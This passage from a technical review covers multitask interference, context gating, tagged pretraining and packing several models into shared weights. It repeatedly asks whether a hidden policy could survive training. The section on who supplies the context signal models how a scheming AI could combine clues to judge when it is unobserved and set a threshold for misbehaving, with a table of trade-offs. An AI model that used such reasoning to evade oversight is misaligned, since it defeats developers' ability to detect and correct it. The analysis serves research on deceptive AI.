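The utility rule describes the best weights, but it doesn't show how gradient steps reach them. Huang and colleagues illustrate the process with two tasks that have one feature each, at right angles. One task supplies 90 per cent of the examples and the other 10 per cent. The shared layer has a width of 1, so all it can do is point in some direction. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the common task's feature. The losses are then

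common task: sin²θ
rare task: cos²θ

and the average loss is 0.9 sin²θ + 0.1 cos²θ = 0.1 + 0.8 sin²θ. At 45 degrees each task has a loss of 0.5. The lowest average, 0.1, is at θ = 0, where the common task has no loss and the rare task has a loss of 1, the highest possible. In this case the network does not compromise at all.

A gradient step on a common example reduces θ by η sin 2θ, and a step on a rare example increases it by the same amount. Since nine steps in ten come from the common task, θ shrinks on average, and the network loses the little it learns from each rare example. With a step size of 0.05 and a starting angle of 10 degrees, one rare step raises the angle to about 11 degrees, and nine common steps then reduce it to about 4.3. After the next ten steps, it is about 1.8 degrees.

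At width 2, both losses can reach zero, and once they do, neither task's gradient moves the weights.

### Why common tasks stop overwriting rare ones

The same mechanism works in larger mixtures. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks on the shared layer has a length of at most

2√(u₁ δ)

where u₁ is the highest utility among the common tasks' features and δ is the loss that these tasks still contribute to the average. If δ falls to a hundredth of its value, this upper limit falls to a tenth. A network wide enough to fit the common tasks almost completely therefore receives only weak gradients from them, and features for a rare task can build up undisturbed.

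If the network is too narrow, it never finishes learning the common tasks. It then keeps a rare feature only if that feature has higher utility than the weakest common feature in the layer. Otherwise, the network may learn the rare feature, but later training steps on common examples will replace it.

To isolate this effect, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then gave the network many examples of it at once. They sized each group of examples to keep the task's overall frequency constant. Narrow networks lost what they learned from one group before the next arrived, while wider networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps reduced learning at every width, but much more steeply in narrow networks.

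Model size can affect whether a hidden policy survives training, as well as whether it reduces performance. Suppose an experimenter trains a hidden policy into a network, then continues with ordinary training only. In a narrow network, this further training would tend to repurpose the width that the hidden policy uses. In a wide network that already fits the ordinary tasks, training on them would do little to change the hidden policy, though weight decay or new tasks that the network had not yet learned could still erode it.

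The toy model exaggerates how much the gradients from common tasks shrink. Its correct answers contain no noise, so a network that fits a task perfectly gets a zero gradient from every example. Nobody can predict the next word of real text with certainty, so a language model still gets a noisy gradient from each batch after the average gradient has become small. The resulting weight updates can still disturb a rare task's features.

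### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models followed the design of OLMo, an open language model, and differed mainly in width. The researchers inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the text, which was very unlikely to contain them otherwise.

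Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half, so to succeed on the test, a model had to learn something about the numbers and not just memorise examples.

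The frequency of the inserted tasks ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, a model received one example every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a run of 50,000 steps.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and the gap appeared in both training loss and accuracy on unseen examples. Huang and colleagues show the accuracies as a colour map without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much rarer a task can be if a model is ten times larger. In the addition task, only larger models trained at the higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to succeed on new examples long after it has fitted the training examples. Larger models also developed an internal ordering of the secret numbers sooner, encoded along a single direction in the first layer's output.

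The models also ended with a higher loss on the comparison task when the researchers inserted it only every 100 batches, with 100 times as many examples each time, than when they included it in every batch.

### Alignment of unrelated gradients

The most direct evidence about interference comes from gradients in the first layer. The researchers chose the neurons the comparison task depended on most and computed the gradient of the task's loss on all 10,000 examples, which gave them a task direction. They then split each batch's gradient into a part from the inserted examples and a part from ordinary text, and measured the cosine between the ordinary-text part and the task direction.

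The cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the task direction was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million weights. It was 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the model with 1 billion, so there the two were almost exactly at right angles. In batches that contained inserted examples of the task, the cosine between the whole gradient and the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million model. In the 20-million model, it varied widely from batch to batch, whether or not the batch contained examples of the task.

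Huang and colleagues treat a positive cosine of 0.10 as a sign of interference, even though it is not gradient conflict in the usual sense. They do so because it comes from chance overlaps that vary from batch to batch and drown out the task signal.

Part of the change follows from the larger number of dimensions. Each neuron takes 192 inputs in the 20-million-parameter model and 2,048 in the 1-billion-parameter model. If the researchers chose equally many neurons in both models, the larger model's gradients had about 11 times as many components. The spread of cosines between random directions would then shrink by a factor of about 3.3, compared with the measured factor of about 4.5. The effect is still real, because unrelated gradients disturb each other less in a wide network. But the narrower spread does not show that the common tasks' gradients had become weak, as the theorem predicts.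 Testing that prediction would also require measuring the gradients' lengths, which cosines leave out.

Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test larger models or models trained on far more data for their size. They also present their account as one of several explanations for the advantages of size. Larger models can represent more complicated functions and need fewer examples to learn a given task. Both advantages could help them with rare tasks even if the tasks never competed.

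### Harm that persisted as width grew

*Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2023) found negative transfer in networks that process graphs, and making the networks wider did not remove it. A graph is a set of points with links between them, such as the users of a website and their friendships. The study used a graph of YouTube users and its 100 largest communities. Each task was to predict whether a user belonged to a particular community. The tasks shared a trunk, and each had its own branch.

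The researchers picked one target community at random and trained it in turn with each of ten others. They then kept the partner that had harmed it most and repeatedly doubled the trunk's width, from 32 to 2,048 neurons. Joint training was worse than separate training at every width. The harm also persisted with a second, more powerful design.

A shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation. In Wu and colleagues' linear model, where each task has one number to predict, a width of 2 is enough for any two tasks. Graph networks are more complicated, but 2,048 neurons should be plenty for two yes-or-no questions. Contradictory answers are also an unlikely explanation, because each task has its own branch.

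Li and colleagues blame differences in community structure. A graph network makes its prediction for a user partly from the users linked to them, directly or through others. The researchers compared how often random walks along these links, starting in different communities, reach each user. They found that these patterns differed greatly between communities, and that tasks with more similar patterns tended to help each other.

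This points to training dynamics, the third cause of harm described earlier. The training set held only 10 per cent of the users in the community and 10 per cent of those outside it. A wide network can probably fit such a small set in many ways, and the partner task can change which of these solutions gradient descent finds. The new solution could fit the training users equally well but do worse on others. Li and colleagues scored predictions for users outside the training set, so their result is compatible with a training loss that did not rise.

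The result also covers only one pair of tasks, selected because it showed the most harm. It shows that widening a network does not always eliminate negative transfer, but not how often widening fails to do so. In Royer and colleagues' experiments with photographs and sketches, by contrast, joint training went from harmful to helpful as models grew.

### Scaling laws with a term for competition

Studies of single mixtures cannot show how quickly competition fades across a wide range of sizes. For that, researchers fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The standard form is

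L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N now stands for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid. A/N^α is the loss due to limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. The fit determines E, A, B, α and β.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) presented an early scaling law with a term for competition between types of data. The paper drew on over 250 training runs with seven types of data, including text, speech, images and code, and models of 8 million to 30 billion weights. As Ma and Narayanan (2026) explain in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, the law gives each pair of data types a constant benefit from training on both and a competition penalty that shrinks with more weights and more data. If the benefit is positive, it must outweigh the penalty beyond some size. The law predicted that speech and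 text would stop competing in a model with 30 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens, and a training run at that scale confirmed this.

Longpre and colleagues fitted a law for models that learn K languages in equal proportions:

L = E + A K^φ/N^α + B K^ψ/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens in the language of interest. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so languages compete for capacity, and each added one increases the loss due to limited model size. It also gave ψ = −0.04, so training on one language helps slightly with the others, reducing the amount of data each one needs.

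By this law, going from K languages to 4K raises the capacity term by about 16 per cent (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16) if the model stays the same size. To keep every language at its old loss with the least computation, a developer would need 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language would then get 32 per cent fewer tokens. These figures imply an α of about 0.45, so in a model ten times larger, the same added languages would cause a little over a third as much extra loss from limited size.

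The training runs showed the same trend directly. The loss penalty relative to a one-language model grew with the number of languages but was smaller in larger models. More training data also reduced the penalty, but less effectively than more weights did.

### Text, images and sound in one model

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent law. It reports 268 experiments on models that learn from text, images and audio, with 457 million to 8.3 billion weights, trained on up to 150 billion tokens. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and each token uses only a few of them, in this case two of 16, plus one that served all tokens.

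The researchers replaced N with an effective number of weights for each kind of data:

N_eff = N exp(c(1 − h))

where h is that kind's share of the training tokens. If c is negative, a smaller share leaves fewer effective weights. The fit gave negative values for all three. The table shows what they imply for data that make up 10 per cent of the mixture:

| Kind of data | c | Effective weights | Rise in the capacity term | Extra loss left in a model ten times larger |
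|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.46 | 0.66N | 15% | 46% |
| Images | −0.85 | 0.47N | 47% | 32% |
| Audio | −1.87 | 0.19N | 71% | 48% |

The last two columns follow from the fitted values of α, which were 0.34 for text, 0.50 for images and 0.32 for audio. When audio makes up a tenth of the tokens, the model learns it as if it had less than a fifth of its weights. Separate experts could in principle have prevented this, but Khandelwal and colleagues found no division of the experts by kind of data, which suggests that text, images and audio all used the same experts.

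In the fitted formula, the effective fraction of the weights is the same at every model size. Competition therefore still occurs in larger models, but it does less harm because losing a given fraction of the weights matters less when there are many. The constant fraction is partly an assumption, because the fit could not have revealed a change with size that the formula cannot represent.

The researchers tested the fit by predicting the losses of three training runs they had not used in it, including one with a 12.6-billion-weight model. Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6 per cent of the measured loss. That is accurate for a total loss but a weaker test of the competition term. For images, the unavoidable loss alone is 5.67, so a 2.6 per cent error is about 0.15, which might be as large as the effect of competition.

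The law also describes interference that a larger model does not reduce. In Khandelwal and colleagues' formulation, one kind of data can change the effective number of tokens of another, separately from its effect on capacity. In an even mixture of text and images, each text token counts as about 0.76 of a token. Each audio token counts as about 0.67 of a token when half the mixture is images, but 0.95 when half is text. Audio's effect on text and images was small and too unstable to distinguish from zero. This interference raises the data term B/D^β, which shrinks with more data but does not depend on model size.

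The harm also depends on the task. When the researchers fitted separate coefficients for describing and generating images, they found that text helped the model describe images but interfered with generating them. A single coefficient for text and images averages over these opposite effects.

Ma and Narayanan raise a further problem with such coefficients. Multimodal data sets usually contain some paired examples, such as an image with its caption, and some unpaired ones. Adding text without images changes the proportion of pairs as well as the amount of text, and earlier studies never varied the pairing separately. In one experiment, their network had to give the last digit of the sum of a written digit and a spoken one, which it could not work out from either digit alone. Unpaired examples did not lower the loss on this task. Paired examples lowered it only after the network had seen enough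 of them, a few thousand in the best case.

Ma and Narayanan held model size fixed within each experiment, but they got qualitatively the same results when they repeated two of the three with networks of other designs and sizes. If a model does worse after an increase in one kind of data, competition for weights may have increased, but their findings suggest that the model may instead have seen too few examples in which the two kinds of data occur together.

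## Networks that switch behaviour on a context signal

A wider network reduces interference by giving tasks more capacity. Using different parts of the network for different tasks can also reduce it. A context signal can select these parts by setting gates, which are numbers that multiply each unit's activation. A gate of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a gate of 0 turns the unit off. If the signal sets different gates to 0 for different tasks, each task runs on its own set of units.

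A silent unit outputs zero whatever its weights are, so the weights leading into and out of it have a gradient of zero. A gradient step on one task therefore does not change any weight that only other tasks use. If each task keeps a random fifth of the units active, it uses 4 per cent of the weights between two hidden layers, because a weight matters to a task only if the units at both ends are active.

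### A hundred tasks in a row

In *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) tested gating on a network that learned tasks one after another. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units each and learned to recognise handwritten digits. For each new task, the researchers scrambled the pixels of all the images in one fixed way. The gates silenced a different random 80 per cent of the hidden units for each task.

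Without gates, the network reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on a single task, but its average over all the tasks fell to 52.5 per cent after ten tasks and 19.1 per cent after a hundred.

The researchers also tried protecting important weights. This adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L = L_new + λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier tasks, Ωᵢ is an estimate of how much those tasks depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which calculates Ωᵢ from how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in the weight. Synaptic intelligence (SI) calculates it from how much the weight's changes lowered the loss during training.

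A second experiment split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, into 100 tasks of ten classes each. All the tasks shared the same ten output units, so a unit might stand for a different class in each task.

| Method | Average accuracy, 100 digit tasks | Average accuracy, 100 photograph tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gates nor protection | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Gates alone | 61.4% | 28.1% |
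| EWC alone | 70.8% | 11.6% |
| SI alone | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| EWC and gates | 95.4% | 52.4% |
| SI and gates | 95.4% | 50.7% |

With gates alone, the network still scored 97.1 per cent after ten digit tasks. It did much worse after a hundred, probably because later tasks reused nearly all the weights that the first task relied on. If the first task uses a weight between the hidden layers, there is a 96 per cent chance that any given later task does not use it. The chance that none of the later tasks uses it is 69 per cent after nine of them, but under 2 per cent after 99. With protection alone, penalties build up until the weights can hardly move, and the network can no longer learn new tasks well. Adding gates leaves more weights unimportant to earlier tasks and therefore free to change. During the hundredth digit task, the weights between the hidden layers moved nearly seven times as far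 with SI and gates as with SI alone.

A later review by Zenke and Laborieux (2024), *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, concludes that gating alone cannot compete with protecting weights, but that the two work well together. This conclusion rests on Masse and colleagues' own digit results, so it is not independent confirmation. On the photograph tasks, gating alone did much better than protecting weights alone. The choice of gates indicates which of a hundred meanings an output unit currently has, whereas protecting weights does not.

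These experiments provide little evidence about whether two tasks fit into one network, because the harm came from the order of training, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' language model. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* points out that forgetting does not occur if training mixes the tasks. The results are therefore mainly relevant to whether a hidden policy would survive further training. If a closed gate silenced the units that only the hidden policy used, those units would receive no gradient from ordinary training, though weight decay could still shrink their weights.

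Such units would also be idle throughout training, which is the loss of capacity that premise 3 requires. How much this loss reduces accuracy depends on how much the task needs the idle units. With 80 per cent of its hidden units silent, the network scored 98.2 per cent on the first digit task, against 98.5 per cent for the full network. The task was so easy that most of the units were barely needed, and a network limited by its capacity would lose more accuracy.

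### Task labels and separate outputs

A network can also receive the task's identity as an ordinary input and learn for itself what to do with it. In many networks, a hidden unit outputs

h = max(0, s + bc)

where s is the weighted sum of its other inputs, c is a label that is 1 on task B and 0 on task A, and b is the weight on the label. If s never exceeds 5 and b is −10, the unit works on task A and is silent on task B. The label has become a gate, at the price of one weight per unit.

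In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to judge the horizontal position of a blurred spot in one task and its vertical position in the other. When training mixed the tasks, the network reached perfect accuracy, and about 20 per cent of its hidden units came to respond only to the feature that mattered in one task. Training on one task after the other produced no such units, and the network applied the second task's rule to both tasks.

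The label was available in both cases, but it never changed within a block of training on one task, so using it did not lower the loss. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reports a further experiment in which the network stopped forgetting once the researchers set the gates by hand, which shows that the architecture could support gating. The toy warehouse assistant's lamp was also constant, always on in training, and this raised the same difficulty for a hidden policy.

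Masse and colleagues compared a task label with full gating. On the digit tasks, SI with a label reached 89.6 per cent accuracy, between the scores for SI alone and SI with gates. On the photographs, adding the label raised SI's accuracy from 12.3 to 42.7 per cent. Most of the gain over SI alone thus came from telling the network which task applied, without silencing particular units.

Another form of gating gives each task its own output layer. When each of the 1,000 photograph classes had a separate output unit and only the current task's ten were switched on, EWC reached 54.9 per cent. Networks reset before every task and tested only on that task averaged 56.5 per cent, so there was little forgetting left to prevent. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes a completely separate network for each task as the extreme case of the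 same idea. Using separate networks rules out both interference and any benefit from sharing.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Large language models increasingly use gates that the network computes from its input. Choi (2025), in *DynamicGate-MLP*, writes such a gate as

p(x) = σ(z(x)/τ)

where z(x) is a score from a small extra network, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ sets how sharply the gate responds. A soft gate multiplies the unit's activation by p itself. A hard gate is 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router makes a similar choice among the experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores.

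Using only a few experts at a time saves computation but does not by itself separate tasks. Routing would separate them only if the router sent them to different experts, which did not happen with text, images and audio in Khandelwal and colleagues' models. If a router picked two of 16 experts at random for each token, two tokens would share no expert about three-quarters of the time, but over thousands of tokens every task would train every expert.

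Tasks may still be separated at a finer scale than experts. Han and colleagues found that language and reasoning tasks depended on largely different neurons, which are much smaller units than experts. A study of experts alone could miss a gate that acts on a few neurons inside each expert.

### One language model for good and bad text

The closest language-model analogue of a network with two policies is a model trained on tagged text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. They scored every sentence or line automatically, then put a "good" tag before those that passed a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. In separate experiments, bad meant offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, or Python code that broke a style guide. The models learned to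 continue both kinds of text. To get the good kind, the researchers started the output with the good tag.

This worked well for offensive language. The average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model that had learned from the same text without tags. The cost in capability depended on the test:

- In predicting the last word of a passage, the tagged models were slightly more accurate than the untagged ones.
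- After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, they came close to the untagged models.
- In writing programs that pass tests, the model trained on tagged code did worse than the untagged one.

Korbak and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, a much larger model of the time, and found a larger difference for models trained with tags. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) suggests that this is because GPT-3's text contains no tags and is therefore unfamiliar to these models, an explanation that does not involve capacity.

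These comparisons show the effect of the tags, not how much learning a second policy harms performance, because the untagged model also had to learn both kinds of text. A model trained only on documents that passed the filter comes closer to having one policy. It did worse than the tagged model on passage prediction. Learning the bad text may have helped the tagged model, but filtering also left less varied text, which the filtered model saw several times. On code, with 100 attempts per program, the filtered model matched the untagged model and the tagged model did not. A fair test of premise 3 would give both models the same amount of fresh, desirable text and add undesirable text to only one.

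Newer studies apply tags to larger models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a tag into harmful passages while training a 1.7-billion-weight model. They report that attacks on the model succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time instead of 38.8 per cent, with no loss on standard benchmarks, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. They also filtered and rewrote harmful text and added examples of refusal, so these figures do not isolate the tag's effect.

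Tags can describe a text's source instead of its quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained with source tags performed better on later tasks when given a suitable one. Starting the output with Wikipedia's web address also made it less toxic, and had a similar but weaker effect on a model trained without them. Ordinary pretraining had evidently taught that model to switch between styles of text in response to the address, though nobody had designed it as a cue.

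### Why a tag can lower the loss

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what a tag does by splitting a prediction into two parts. If f is the source of a text, a model without tags in effect computes

p(next word | context) = Σ_f p(next word | context, f) × p(f | context)

Without a source tag, a language model has to infer the source from the context and then predict the next word given that source. With a tag, it no longer has to infer the source. The lowest loss it can reach therefore falls by the information the tag gives about the coming text beyond what the context already gives.

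Suppose formal texts always use "you", and informal ones use "you" and "u" equally often. If the context leaves both sources equally likely, the best possible loss on this word is 0.56 without a tag and 0.35 with one. If the context already makes an informal source 99 per cent likely, the tag lowers the loss by only 0.007.

The equation also shows why an untagged model is easy to manipulate, because whoever writes the context controls the inference. A few informal sentences can move the model into an informal style. Tags in the text do not fully prevent this. When Korbak and colleagues searched for prompts that elicit bad text, their tagged models were more robust than untagged ones, but the search was still making progress after ten rounds.

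Castillo and colleagues therefore feed their signal through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter. The signal carries 844 features of the next stretch of text. They report that their 3-billion-weight model stays steerable under adversarial prompts that make the alternatives they tested fail, without becoming less fluent.

### Who supplies the signal

In most of these experiments, a researcher provides the context signal. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) contrasts the external cue in Masse and colleagues' method with gates that arise from a network's own activity. Masse and colleagues say that their method cannot identify the current task. A schemer would have to identify it without help, since nobody tells it when it is free from oversight.

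Some tagged models infer the context signal themselves. Maini and colleagues' model predicts its harmfulness tag like any other token, and a search procedure avoids continuations that make the tag likely. Castillo and colleagues' model predicts the features of the next stretch of text when nobody supplies them. The predictor is small, with one weight vector for each of the 844 features, each as long as the model's final layer is wide. The predictor works because the rest of the model already computes the information it needs.

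Both models learned from labelled examples, which a schemer would lack because no training episode is labelled "real opportunity". Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a network has difficulty identifying contexts it never sees together, because it cannot compare them directly during learning, and they report that inferring the context has proved difficult in practice. Their warning comes from networks that learn a series of tasks with little prior knowledge, whereas a language model may have read about how developers train, test and release models, and could use that to reason about its situation.

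A model needs little capacity for the final step of inferring whether it is being overseen. If it already represents 20 clues about oversight, such as whether a user's files look invented, it can combine them in a weighted sum with 20 weights and compare the result with a threshold. Computing the clues takes most of the work, both during training and afterwards.

The gate must also be hard, meaning that it switches at a threshold. If a scheming model instead followed its hidden policy with a probability equal to its belief that it is unobserved, a 1 per cent belief would make it misbehave in one training episode out of a hundred. A threshold prevents this, but the model can still mistake training for a real opportunity and lose reward by misbehaving. It can also mistake a real opportunity for training and behave well, an error that produces no training signal.

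Suppose the sum of the clues follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in training and on a higher value d in real opportunities. The schemer acts when the sum exceeds its threshold.

| Threshold | Mistakes per million training episodes | Real opportunities taken if d = 2 | Real opportunities taken if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 16% | 84% |
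| 4 | 32 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 16% |

A cautious schemer can therefore make its training losses tiny even if it recognises oversight badly, but it then misses almost every real opportunity. Only better clues, which raise d, ease this trade-off.

Each mistake in training produces a gradient, which could raise the threshold, improve the clues or weaken the hidden goal. Any of these would prevent the same mistake, so a falling rate of misbehaviour does not show which of them happened.

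A schemer would have to judge from context whether it is in training or real use, and developers write much of that context. The more closely training episodes resemble real use, the smaller d becomes. At d = 0, a schemer that takes 16 per cent of its real opportunities to misbehave also misbehaves in 16 per cent of its training episodes, whatever its threshold is based on.

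## Packing several independent models into one set of weights

Silencing units gives each task part of the network to itself. Researchers have also stored several complete models in the same weights and retrieved each one with a key. The key may be a mask that switches off some of the weights, or a list of signs that multiply the inputs. Like other multitask experiments, these are mainly relevant to premises 2 and 3.

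### Pruning a network to make room

Deleting many of a trained network's weights often does little harm. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, use the freed weights for new tasks:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In every layer, set the smallest weights to zero, usually the lowest 50 or 75 per cent by absolute size.
3. Retrain the remaining weights for a while to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
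4. Train on the next task, changing only the free weights. The frozen weights stay in use, so the new task can build on their features.
5. Prune the new task's weights in the same way, and repeat until no free weights remain.

When the network runs a task, a mask resets to zero every weight that later tasks added. This restores exactly the network the task had before, so later tasks don't reduce its accuracy. The first task loses accuracy only from pruning. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights available to it, the first keeps 25 per cent of the network, the second 19 per cent and the third 14 per cent, which leaves 42 per cent for a fourth.

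Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They added three tasks, each with its own output layer: identifying bird species, car models and flower types. The table gives error rates on new images, with those for the added tasks averaged over all six training orders.

| Task | Separate networks | Packed, ImageNet keeps 50% of weights | Packed, ImageNet keeps 25% of weights |
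|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 22.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% |
| Cars | 14.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Flowers | 8.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% |

Freeing half of the ImageNet task's weights for other tasks raised its error by 0.9 percentage points, and freeing three quarters raised it by 2.5. The extra weights lowered the error on cars by more than 2 points. The tasks competed for weights, but VGG-16 had enough to do all four fairly well.

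A much larger second task gave similar results. The researchers added Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene, to a network in which ImageNet kept half of the weights. The packed network's error on scenes was 1.1 points higher than a separate network's. A network that other researchers had trained on both tasks at once did 1.5 points better than the packed one on scenes but 4.2 points worse on ImageNet. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain most of that ImageNet loss, since the two networks had the same design.

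Related tasks can still need many new weights. Keeping all the ImageNet features and training only a new output layer gave an error of 56 per cent on cars. With free weights in every layer, the error fell to about 16 per cent. The features learned from recognising 1,000 kinds of object were evidently not enough for telling cars apart, although the argument from shared competence suggests they would provide most of what the network needs.

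PackNet's results may also understate how much a hidden policy would raise the loss. PackNet learned the ImageNet task with every weight available and pruned some only afterwards. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, point out that pruned networks keep their accuracy, but that nobody had trained equally small networks from scratch to the same accuracy. Weights that a finished network can do without may still have helped it learn. A policy that occupied them from the start could therefore raise the loss by more than pruning does.

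### Storing models under random signs

Cheung and colleagues' own method, parameter superposition, lets every task use every weight. It adds the models together in one matrix and retrieves each with its key:

W = Σₖ Wₖ Cₖ⁻¹

yₖ = W Cₖ x

Here Wₖ is model k's weight matrix for one layer, x is the layer's input, and Cₖ is the key, which in general rotates the input. The simplest key is a list of random signs, +1 or −1, one for each of the layer's M inputs. To store a model, one multiplies the weights on each input by that input's sign and adds the result to the shared matrix. To use the model, one multiplies the inputs by the same signs. Each sign times itself is 1, so this recovers the model's own weights unchanged but leaves the other models' weights with scrambled signs.

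Suppose a unit with four inputs stores two models. Model 1 has weights (2, 1, 1, 2) and the key (+, +, +, +), and model 2 has weights (1, 3, 3, 1) and the key (+, −, +, −). The stored weights are (3, −2, 4, 1). For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), model 1 alone would output 6 and model 2 alone would output 8. The stored weights give 3 − 2 + 4 + 1 = 6 with the first key and 3 + 2 + 4 − 1 = 8 with the second, which are both correct. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), however, they give 3 with either key instead of 2 and 1, because the unwanted model cancels out only if many inputs contribute.

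With more inputs, the cancellation becomes more reliable. Suppose that each of the M terms in the wanted sum has size a and that all have the same sign, so the signal is Ma. Another stored model with weights of similar size adds M terms of size a with random signs. Such a sum averages zero and has a typical size of √M · a. With K models in the matrix, the other K − 1 add noise of about √((K − 1)M) · a. Dividing by the signal gives

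relative noise ≈ √((K − 1)/M)

At M = 2,048, this is 0.02 for two models and 0.15 for fifty.

Cheung and colleagues reach the same estimate in their paper's appendix: each extra model adds a variance of about 1/M of the squared signal, so K models give (K − 1)/M. For sign keys, this assumes that all the inputs contribute about equally to the signal. If 60 per cent of the terms are positive and 40 per cent negative, the signal shrinks to 0.2Ma while the noise stays the same, and fifty models then give a relative noise of 0.77. M also differs between layers. The first layer of a network that reads handwritten digits has only 784 inputs, one for each pixel, so fifty models give a relative noise of 0.25 there, even if the hidden layers are much wider.

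Cheung and colleagues train the shared matrix on each task with that task's key in place, rather than training the models separately and then adding them up. They show that a gradient step then changes the retrieved model almost as it would if that model were trained alone, and adds noise to the other models.

They tested this on fifty scrambled-digit tasks in a row, like those of Masse and colleagues, with 1,000 gradient steps for each. After the last task, the network with sign keys averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy on the last ten tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent for an ordinary network. Widening the two hidden layers from 128 to 2,048 units improved the results with sign keys. At the largest width, accuracy on the first task hardly changed while the network learned the other 49.

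As in Masse and colleagues' tests, the gap between 97.6 and 61.8 per cent reflects the order of training, not a difference in capacity. Later training had the least time to disturb the last ten tasks.

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test in *Supermasks in Superposition*, extending the sequence to 250 tasks. They used rotation keys, which had worked best in Cheung and colleagues' experiments. The noise figures below come from applying the formula to the connections between the two hidden layers.

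| Tasks stored | Noise, hidden layers of 1,024 and 1,024 | Accuracy | Noise, hidden layers of 300 and 100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 97.2% | 0.17 | 94.8% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 94.7% | 0.40 | 83.6% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 87.8% | 0.57 | 64.6% |
| 250 | 0.49 | 61.1% | 0.91 | 36.7% |

Separate models reached about 97 per cent accuracy in the wider network and 95 per cent in the narrower one. Storing ten models in the same weights barely reduced accuracy. Storing fifty reduced it by 2 percentage points in the wider network and 11 in the narrower one. Accuracy fell gradually as models were added, with no sharp capacity limit. A network with an aligned-looking policy and a hidden one would hold only two models, which is the case with the least accuracy loss.

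The memory a key needs depends on its type. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights, a sign key takes 1,000 signs. A general rotation key takes a million numbers, as many as a separate layer would, so it saves no memory.

### Masks over random weights

Wortsman and colleagues' method never trains the weights. It starts with random weights, each either +c or −c, and learns a mask for each task that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero. Gradient steps adjust a score for each weight, and the mask keeps the weights with high enough scores. Researchers call a mask that makes a random network perform well a supermask. Since the weights never change, a new task cannot disturb an old one.

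Using this method, a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units learned 2,500 scrambled-digit tasks with an average accuracy of about 93.5 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for separate models. On ImageNet photographs, split into 100 tasks of ten classes, the method averaged 89.6 per cent, compared with 92.6 per cent for separate networks. The masks took 195 megabytes of storage, compared with 102 for a single network and over 10,000 for the separate networks.

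These results reveal little about how much fits into a set of weights, because all the information about the tasks is in the masks. An uncompressed mask has one bit for every weight, so 2,500 masks take up 78 times as many bits as the weights would at 32 bits each. An ordinary network has nowhere to store such masks except in its own weights. PackNet's masks are much smaller because they only record which task first used each weight, which takes 2 bits per weight for four tasks.

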